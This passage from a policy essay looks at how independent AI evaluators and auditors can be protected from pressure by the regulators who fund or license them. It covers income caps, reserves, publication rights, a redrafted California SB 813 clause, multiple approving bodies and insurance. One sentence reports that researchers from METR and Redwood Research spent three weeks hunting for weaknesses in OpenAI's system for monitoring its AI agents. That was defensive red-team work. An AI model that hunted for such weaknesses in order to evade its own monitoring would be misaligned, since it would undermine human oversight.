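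None of these rules limits money from governments. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a funder and a partner. It also has a contract with the European AI Office that covers methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. SecureBio, a member of FAR.AI's consortium, describes the consortium's work as its second major government contract, after one from the American government's AI testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Having two government clients makes SecureBio less dependent on either. FAR.AI may work for governments free of charge, so its work for a regulator could matter to it without appearing in its accounts.

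In the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR makes accurate and impartial "assessments of companies" its highest priority and promises to disclose in them any conflict it hasn't been able to mitigate. It would need to make the same promise for assessments of governments if it ever reviewed one of the European AI Office's tests, because it might be judging methods it had helped to develop. The gap is minor because METR's contract with the Office is public and brings in only a small part of its income. METR could close the gap by adding the words "and public bodies".

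In September 2024, METR publicly recommended that the US AI Safety Institute expand its draft guidance on drawing out a model's full capabilities and on making safeguards robust, according to METR's *Updates*. This is weak evidence of how METR would treat a body that licensed it, because METR was responding to a draft and the institute had no licence to take away.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants and investments from any organisation for which Apollo runs evaluations, and allows only payment under the evaluation contract. The rule also covers governments, perhaps by accident. A regulator could pay Apollo the market rate for a particular evaluation but couldn't also give it a general grant and later threaten to withdraw it. Applied to METR, the rule would forbid having the British institute as both funder and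 partner if the partnership involved running evaluations for the institute.

METR contributed to the voluntary AEF-1 standard (METR's *Careers*), and SecureBio helped to develop it. SecureBio explains how it meets the standard's requirements on access, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and sensitive information. It rejects any funding that depends on the results, which would rule out such funding from a government as well as a company. But its rules against outside control of its assessments and against redacting results to hide unfavourable findings mention only AI developers.

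SecureBio's account mentions governments only among the experts it may consult on whether information is too dangerous to publish. Such advice is valuable in biology because officials may know about threats that outsiders don't. But a government that had written or approved the test would have its own reasons to recommend secrecy. SecureBio tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, which would help in this case too, provided it also disclosed who had recommended the redaction.

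*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with 48 authors led by AVERI's Miles Brundage, does name political influence as a threat to auditors. Its specific safeguards are mostly about industry:

- mandatory disclosure of an auditor's financial relationships, which could reveal government money too
- standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs, in either direction
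- new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit

An auditor following these rules could still hire the official who had just renewed its approval, or its director could take a job at the approving body. A waiting period for moves between auditors and government would prevent this, but would also make it harder for governments to hire people who understand AI.

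The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving the nonprofit's standards. Auditors would then depend heavily on the nonprofit. Another proposal could reduce that dependence by having AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors' quality, so a good auditor could earn a reputation that didn't come from its approving body.

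AVERI has little reason to fear losing approval. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million and that Brundage sees it as a think tank that doesn't want to conduct audits. An organisation like this can criticise approval rules on behalf of auditors that are afraid to. But unless auditors tell it how officials behave during audits, it will usually know less about this than they do.

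### A ceiling on income from one public body

An evaluator could extend FAR.AI's 10% cap to governments. Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million a year, $6 million of it from one regulator, and needs at least $7 million to keep its core staff. If the regulator drops it, the nonprofit has $4 million a year left and must find another $3 million or start dismissing those staff.

Suppose it now decides to take no more than 25% of its income from any one public body.

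| | Income from the regulator | Other income | Total | Share lost if the regulator leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | 60% |
| 25% ceiling, and it finds new clients | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $10 million | 25% |
| 25% ceiling, but it finds no new clients | $1.3 million | $4 million | $5.3 million | 25% |

If the evaluator finds new clients, the remaining $7.5 million covers its core costs and it can survive a dispute with the regulator. Without new clients, the ceiling shrinks the organisation by almost half, even without a dispute. A 10% ceiling would let it accept only about $440,000 from the regulator. A young evaluator might therefore start with a high ceiling and lower it each year as it finds other work.

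A useful ceiling would cover all the income that depends on one body's approval, whoever pays it. Suppose $5 million of the $7.5 million in the second row comes from developers that need an approved auditor. If the regulator withdraws its approval, the evaluator loses that $5 million and the $2.5 million the regulator itself pays, which together make up 75% of its income. Under a compulsory licence, a firm that sells only licensed audits would have to change its business to meet such a ceiling.

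Because a ceiling would also weaken the approval's power to deter cheating, the evaluator would still need outside checks on its work.

### Reserves and a separate audit unit

Savings can give an evaluator time to contest a decision. In the example without a ceiling, covering the $3 million annual gap for 18 months would take a reserve of $4.5 million. The evaluator could then keep its core staff while it appealed or looked for other clients, though it still couldn't do licensed work.

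Few evaluators can easily set aside so much money. Barnes, the founder of METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, so how many it can hire depends partly on how much it raises. Money held in reserve can't pay those salaries, and donors may prefer to fund research.

An evaluator could also put its approved audits in a separate company with its own staff, accounts and board. The research organisation could then continue if the company lost its approval, and could publish criticism of official tests without using anything the auditors had learned in confidence.

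*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR keeps sensitive technical and policy projects apart, so that only researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. This shows that a fairly small organisation can keep its teams from sharing evidence, but not that it can keep one team's interests from affecting what another publishes.

A shared director might ask the researchers to soften a report because the audit company's approval is up for renewal. The audit company should therefore have no right to review the researchers' work, and the research organisation shouldn't rely on the audit company's profits. Even then, officials might treat the two as one organisation and hold the researchers' criticism against the auditors. Two separate organisations would also each need their own managers and lawyers, which a team of ten could hardly afford.

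### Agreeing terms before work starts

An evaluator usually has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, because it can still decline the work. That is the best time to agree that it may publish after giving, say, 30 days' notice, and that officials who don't reply in time can't block the report. The contract should also list the permitted reasons for redaction and let the evaluator disclose any disagreement. SecureBio reserves the right to publish its own report alongside a company's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. An evaluator working for a regulator could ask for the same right.

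A public log of the evaluator's contacts with the regulator might reveal informal pressure, which publication rights don't. For each contact, it could record the date, the officials involved, whether they asked for changes to a draft and what the evaluator did in response. An investigator could then see whether a finding disappeared after an official called it "disappointing". The log would also protect officials from false accusations if it showed they had only pointed out an error.

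Such a log might make officials less candid, and some entries would reveal security problems or confidential information about a developer. The evaluator could leave out security details, delay publication by six months and let an outside reviewer see the full version. But the log can't show when an evaluator guesses what officials want without ever discussing the report with them.

An evaluator could also publicly promise to leave if officials suppress its findings. The promise needs a clear trigger, such as officials blocking a conclusion for a reason the contract doesn't permit. The evaluator also needs the right to announce its departure, because leaving silently wouldn't warn anyone. Apollo already refuses work that would misrepresent its results, which comes close to such a promise.

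The promise is believable only if the evaluator can afford to keep it. Officials would have little reason to believe an organisation with 60% of its income at stake and no savings. Leaving a contract is also much easier than giving up a compulsory licence, so licensed auditors would do better to promise to end the affected job and explain why publicly.

### What refusal can cost

An evaluator that refuses a regulator's terms might lose access and influence. METR refuses company money and doesn't seem to have lost either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to four leading developers' internal models as unprecedented. In October 2026 METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. But a regulator may react differently to an evaluator that refuses exclusivity,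 because the refusal denies the regulator something it wants, whereas a company saves money when METR works for free. METR is also unusually well known, so a new evaluator would probably have less success with the same policy.

If the most careful bidder for a government contract insists on a right to publish, officials can choose another that doesn't. The public might then get worse tests as well as more secrecy. A careful evaluator inside an exclusive arrangement could at least improve the official test, which may justify accepting a short contract with narrow restrictions. A clause that kept the evaluator from publicly warning about that test would be harder to justify.

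Evaluators would have more influence if they refused exclusive terms together. The AI Evaluator Forum could add protection from regulators to its AEF-1 standard, so that a regulator wanting exclusive terms would have to choose an evaluator that doesn't follow it. An agreement among evaluators not to bid for a contract could cause problems under competition law, so a shared rule about publication rights would probably be safer. This would work only if enough competent evaluators joined and kept to the rule when a large contract was at stake.

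For now, evaluators with generous donors can most easily refuse exclusive arrangements, but Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a lasting system of outside assessment. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. A firm that relies on such fees may have to accept a regulator's terms that METR, which is funded by donations, could reject.

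Donations also create dependence. Epoch AI's *Funders* records that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $8.5 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. A donor can stop giving without explaining why or allowing an appeal, so in this respect an evaluator may have less protection from its donors than from the agency under AB 1405. But a donor can't forbid an evaluator to work, and the donor usually has no official test or decision to defend. METR's many donors give it some security, though philanthropic funds with similar priorities might all reduce their support at once.

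## How the law can limit a regulator's hold over auditors

An auditor can refuse bad contracts and look for other income, but only legislators can limit what officials may do to it. Most of the legal safeguards have the drawback that they make it harder to remove bad auditors as well as critics.

### Written grounds, reasons and an outside appeal

Vague grounds for withdrawing approval make it easier for an official to find a pretext for punishing an auditor's criticism. A legislature can restrict the grounds to a fixed list and tie each one to something an outsider could check, such as missing working papers or a false statement in an application. SB 813's list is open-ended. Under the text on GovBuddy, the agency must also review and revise its criteria regularly, so an auditor's obligations can change after it is designated.

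The March 2025 version of the bill had five grounds for revoking an auditor's designation. One applied when a model that the auditor had certified caused significant harm, according to California's Senate Judiciary Committee. Officials would struggle to use that ground against a critic whose clients had harmed nobody. But accidents depend partly on luck, so a careful auditor could lose its designation after one accident while a careless auditor kept its own. That version also let the Attorney General accept or reject an auditor's plan but not modify it. Officials couldn't have deleted an inconvenient test themselves, but they could have kept rejecting the plan until the applicant deleted it.

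Officials who must give written reasons commit to an explanation that a court can compare with their treatment of other auditors. For this to work, the approving body should also publish the complaints it decided not to pursue, without naming the auditors. A critic could then show that other auditors had done the same thing and kept their approval. Publishing these complaints takes staff time, and readers may guess the names in a field with a few dozen organisations.

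An appeal is more useful if someone outside the approving body hears it. California has an Office of Administrative Hearings, whose judges hear cases for many state agencies, but often the judge only proposes a decision, which the agency can reject. A law on AI auditors would need to make the judge's decision binding unless a court overturned it.

The law also has to settle whether the auditor keeps its approval during the appeal. For the hypothetical auditor, approval is worth $21 million over five years, and a critical report raises the chance of withdrawal by 5 percentage points. Suppose an appeal takes 18 months, costs $500,000 and overturns 80% of retaliatory withdrawals.

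| What the law provides | Expected cost of the critical report |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $1.05 million |
| An appeal, but no approval in the meantime | $0.49 million |
| An appeal, with approval in the meantime | $0.17 million |

In the second case, an auditor that wins its appeal still loses 18 months' profit, or $6.3 million. The 80% chance of winning is also optimistic, because banks and credit unions seldom won their appeals.

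If auditors keep their approval, a careless one could go on signing certificates for 18 months. Legislators could allow an immediate suspension when the auditor's work is putting people in danger, with a hearing within two weeks. In other cases, the auditor could keep working while a second auditor checked its reports.

### Redrafting California's clause on conduct

Even a closed list needs one general ground. SB 813's covers "conduct that reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO". A narrower version could read:

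> (5) Dishonesty or serious incompetence in applying for designation, conducting an audit or reporting its results.
>
> (5.1) The agency must not use an IVO's criticism of the agency, its standards or state policy as evidence against the IVO, or as a reason to investigate it, unless the IVO knew the criticism was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. This paragraph does not permit an IVO to disclose confidential information.
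>
> (5.2) If an IVO shows that such criticism contributed to the suspension or termination of its designation, the agency must restore the designation unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the criticism.

The first paragraph limits the ground to an auditor's professional work. It would still cover a firm that sold a client advance notice of its tests, but not an interview or a blog post. The exception for deliberate or reckless falsehoods comes from the test American defamation law uses when public officials sue their critics. The burden of proof in the last paragraph resembles the one federal law places on agencies accused of punishing whistleblowers.

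The US Constitution already gives auditors some of this protection. In a 1996 case about a rubbish haulier in Kansas, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for criticism. An auditor could cite that case. The redraft would mainly help before anyone sues, because the auditor would know which statements are safe and officials would know what they would have to prove.

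A careless auditor might try to use the new clause to keep its designation. Suppose an IVO's own method requires 60 tests, but it runs six and certifies a model that would have failed several of the others. When it learns that the agency is investigating, it publishes an essay attacking the agency's standards. The essay wouldn't protect the IVO, because its working papers show only six tests and the investigation began before the essay appeared. The agency can easily prove that it would have ended the designation anyway.

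The agency would struggle more if the essay came first and the agency's complaint was about the auditor's judgment, for example that it ran all 60 tests but chose them badly. Experts might disagree about the choice, and the agency might not meet the high standard of proof. A mediocre auditor could then keep its designation, and one that expected trouble could publish criticism every few months to prepare its defence. An ordinary standard of proof would reduce this problem but make retaliation easier to disguise. Legislators could reasonably use the ordinary standard for failures that documents can prove, such as missing records, and the higher one for disputes about judgment.

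The redraft would also make the agency ignore some evidence. If an auditor's essay contains an elementary statistical mistake, the auditor may be making the same mistake in its audits, but the agency couldn't use the essay as grounds for an investigation. It would have to find the mistake through regularly scheduled inspections of every IVO, whatever the IVO had published.

### Fixed terms and a separate approving body

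Officials can't threaten an auditor on a fixed term with early removal unless it has done something seriously wrong. But the auditor still has to think about renewal. Under the three-year terms in SB 813's early drafts, an auditor would have spent a third of its time within a year of a renewal decision. Longer terms would reduce this pressure but leave weak auditors in place for longer.

A better rule would require officials to renew approval unless they could prove one of the grounds for withdrawal, and approval would continue if they did nothing. The end of the term would then mainly be a deadline for inspecting the auditor. An approving body with too few staff might renew auditors it hadn't inspected, so the law should also require it to publish the date of each auditor's last inspection.

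Legislators can also bar the officials who write audit standards from approving auditors. In one draft of SB 813, the state commission that wrote the standards would also have developed the procedures for suspending auditors, according to CalMatters. An auditor that criticised a standard would have been criticising the same body that set the rules for suspending auditors.

An agency that promotes an industry has a similar conflict when it also regulates that industry. The United States Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The FRONTIER Act would give the job of licensing AI auditors to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and already contains the government's AI testing centre. Congress could give the licensing to an independent commission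 instead.

The people who write a test are often the best judges of whether an auditor has used it properly, so an approving body that doesn't write the tests would have to hire its own experts or ask the test writers for advice. Separating the two roles also achieves little if one politician can dismiss the heads of both bodies.

### Several approving bodies

If any one of several bodies can approve an auditor, and each accepts the others' approvals, no single body can put the auditor out of business. But this also lets a bad auditor apply to each body until one approves it.

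In the following illustration, each body has a 5% chance of dropping a good auditor for its criticism and a 20% chance of approving a bad one. The bodies decide independently, and an auditor needs approval from only one of them.

| Number of approving bodies | Chance that a critic loses every approval | Chance that a bad auditor gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 36% |
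| 3 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 67% |

The second body provides nearly all the protection, and each further body gives bad auditors another chance at approval, so two or three bodies are probably better than five. Real approving bodies talk to one another, so an auditor that one of them distrusts may have trouble with the rest, and the protection will be weaker than in the table. Auditors' shopping for a lenient body could also be a worse problem than in the table if the bodies depend on auditors' fees, because each would earn more by being lenient.

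European accreditation law prevents this kind of shopping. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with one another. They regularly examine each other's work, and authorities across the EU accept their certificates. But a laboratory can usually apply only to the body in its own country, so that body keeps a strong hold over it.

A less restrictive rule would let auditors choose which body to apply to for approval but require them to disclose every earlier refusal. A body that approved an auditor another had refused would have to explain why in writing. An unfair refusal would stay on the auditor's record but wouldn't by itself prevent approval elsewhere.

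If one body's withdrawal of approval automatically ended an auditor's recognition everywhere, each additional body would be another that could put the auditor out of business. Each body should therefore review the evidence itself before following another's withdrawal, even though a dishonest auditor could then keep working elsewhere for a few months.

California could begin by accepting audits rather than auditors, since SB 813 already directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits and other reports prepared to meet substantially similar requirements. A second full approving body would be more expensive because it would duplicate much of the first one's work.

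### A right to publish, with or without approval

Even if its approval is safe, an auditor may have signed a contract that forbids it to publish. A statute could give every auditor the right to publish its conclusions, including criticism of official standards, and void any contract term or condition of approval that restricts this right. If the statute didn't void such terms, a developer or an agency could ask the auditor to sign the right away.

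SB 813 contains a useful model for redactions, although it applies only to an IVO's yearly report. The IVO, rather than the developer or the agency, decides what to remove, and may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If legislators extended the rule to audit conclusions, they should also give the developer a few days to warn the auditor about dangerous details the auditor had overlooked. Some developers might still show auditors less, so auditors would need a right of access as well as a right to publish.

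A duty to publish criticism of the official standards could protect auditors better than a right to do so. Legislators could require every IVO to state each year what the standards fail to cover, so that no auditor would stand out for criticising them. Some would write a bland paragraph, but readers could compare it with the other auditors' statements.

Researchers without approval also need to be free to test models and publish the results. They have no approval to lose, and the public can compare their reports with those of approved auditors. AB 1405 could expressly exempt anyone who evaluates a system for research, journalism or public information and doesn't present the result as proof of legal compliance. The state could also require registration only for using the title of registered auditor, not for doing audits. Customers could check who was registered, and nobody would need the state's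 permission to examine a developer's safety controls. But incompetent firms could sell audits to customers who didn't check the register.

Legislators can require audits without requiring auditors to be approved. Langenbucher explains that New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software but doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or credential. She also cites a 2022 survey of people working in algorithmic auditing, who supported mandatory audits but had little enthusiasm for accreditation. Their view may reflect knowledge of the field, but it may also reflect self-interest, since some of them would have had to apply for accreditation.

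### Who pays and who chooses

Even an auditor with secure approval has reason to please whoever chooses it for its next job. SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at reasonable market rates. A reform could keep that rule but have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, so a developer that disliked a report couldn't switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

Koivula and Tlaie would give that choice to the nonprofit running the common fund they propose. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. They would also require assessors to change clients after a set period, as Britain does with auditors of listed companies. No single developer could then punish an assessor by withholding work. But the developers would together have started the fund and would supply most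 of its money, so an assessor might still hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed all of them, such as a weakness in a safety method they share.

If the state ran the fund, assessors would depend on the state instead. The danger is greatest if the body that approves assessors also controls the fund and can quietly stop giving work to a critic.

Random assignment, as in Gujarat, removes most of the regulator's discretion over which auditor gets which job. Anyone can check the lottery if the organisers publish the list of eligible auditors and the method of drawing in advance.

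A lottery is harder to run for AI audits because there are few auditors and they have different skills. Suppose a fund has 12 approved auditors. Only five can assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and two of those have a conflict of interest with the developer, which leaves three in the draw. Whoever decides which auditors count as biology experts can exclude a critic before the draw, so auditors need the right to appeal that decision too.

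Random assignment would also make it harder for small auditors to plan. If four auditors are eligible for four audits a year and each draw is independent, an auditor has a 32% chance of getting no work that year. The fund could prevent this by giving every eligible auditor one audit before giving any of them a second. An incompetent auditor would also get its share until the approving body removed it.

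Koivula and Tlaie would also give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The law could extend the channel to cover interference by officials. Reports about officials should go to someone outside the approving body, such as the California State Auditor, who already investigates other state agencies.

### Should licensed auditors compete?

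Taking the choice of auditor away from developers conflicts with an influential proposal to let them choose among competing private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed this system for AI, using attacks on the AI models in commercial drones as its example. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and the system would regulate both companies.

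The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes a system in which governments license and oversee private regulators, which in turn monitor developers. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose requiring developers to buy oversight from these private regulators. The government would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find the best technical ways of meeting them. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters.

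This design could reduce the government's hold over auditors in one respect, because officials who set only the goals have no test of their own to defend. But they still have to decide whether each licensed regulator is meeting the goals, and catastrophes are too rare to show this. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a given developer causes a catastrophe. A developer that just meets this goal has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of whose regulator was better. Officials would have to judge methods, records and smaller incidents instead, which would give them back much of their discretion.

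Fathom supports a voluntary version in which developers that pass receive some protection from lawsuits. On its page for *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, Fathom promises a "race to the top" in safety standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded in April 2025 that Fathom sponsored SB 813 and hoped to receive a designation itself. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but Fathom also told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify, which may not provide much competition.

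Scholl expects competition to reward speed and leniency. A developer wants a quick, cheap pass, so an auditor that does more than the minimum loses business. In some markets, customers demand strictness, as when people who buy a building want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. But buyers of AI products may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

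He also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would deter bad work. The accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose penalties on developers, but Scholl notes that Fathom's auditors could only refuse certification, which would lose them a customer. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but he argues that it would also remove auditors' reason to develop better tests, the main benefit that supporters of competition promise.

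Scholl's argument that auditors will become lenient is convincing where developers choose their auditors and failures are rare. His argument against random assignment is weaker, because auditors can compete for something other than developers' approval. A fund could choose auditors by lottery, give better odds to those whose results other teams had reproduced, and pay separately for new tests that found real flaws. With so few audits, it would be difficult to measure auditors' performance fairly. Nobody has tried either system on advanced AI, so the promised improvement in testing and the race to leniency are both predictions.

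Hadfield and Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, support regulatory markets, but in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* they accept that private governance can't replace what only government can do. Scholl objects partly to the idea that the two roles can be kept apart. Freedman hopes that independent verification would "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but that this fact hasn't kept them out of politics.

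### Insurance and accreditation

The law could also require developers to carry liability insurance instead of relying on licensed verifiers, as Weil (2026) proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire honest evaluators, and the government wouldn't need to approve them. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that bankrupts it from one ten times as bad. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward outside assessments, warn that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could affect the whole world at once.

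Courts could punish careless auditors directly, which would leave less for the approving body to do. Langenbucher rejects strict liability, under which an auditor would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Experts still disagree about basic concepts such as fairness, and an auditor that can't tell what a court will expect might demand far more precautions than are useful. Liability for carelessness is also unpredictable. After a French company sold defective breast implants, French courts held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable but German courts didn't, although both were judging the same conduct under the same European directive.

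She instead proposes accreditation on the model of the EU's notified bodies, because new AI auditors have no reputation to lose and so are tempted to win clients by being lenient. Accreditation would check their competence and independence before they began work. She means independence from clients and their competitors, so her proposal would also need the safeguards above to protect auditors from the accrediting authority.

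As Langenbucher points out, an accountant's licence certifies general fitness to audit, while a notified body is designated under the particular law whose requirements it checks. An authority that grants this law-specific approval probably has more reason to care what the auditor thinks of that law.

Langenbucher also proposes that auditors publish their methods and standards, together with a short certificate or score for each client. This would make capture easier to detect, because outsiders could see when an auditor dropped a difficult test. Auditors would lose some trade secrets, and Langenbucher accepts that early publication might lead the field to settle on poor methods too soon.

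### Public bodies as auditors

A government that tests a model itself doesn't need to approve an auditor to test it. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They find that public bodies' involvement in these steps varies widely. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

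The recommendation that public bodies take part in the most safety-critical AI tests could require hundreds of government employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Governments would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts as AI companies, which usually pay more.

Stein and colleagues expect public scrutiny to keep a public body independent. They also assume that auditors want to be chosen again, so those appointed by the government will do good work and those chosen by developers will be lenient. They call these descriptions idealised and acknowledge that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest in practice. The assumption about appointed auditors holds only if the government wants good work. A government that wanted a particular model to pass could reward leniency just as a developer would.

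Public auditing moves the problem inside the government, where ministers may control the evaluators' budget, staff and publications. The evaluators would need a legal right to publish and a director whom ministers couldn't easily dismiss. Private auditors and the government could each repeat a sample of the other's tests. If both could publish their results, neither could easily hide a disagreement.
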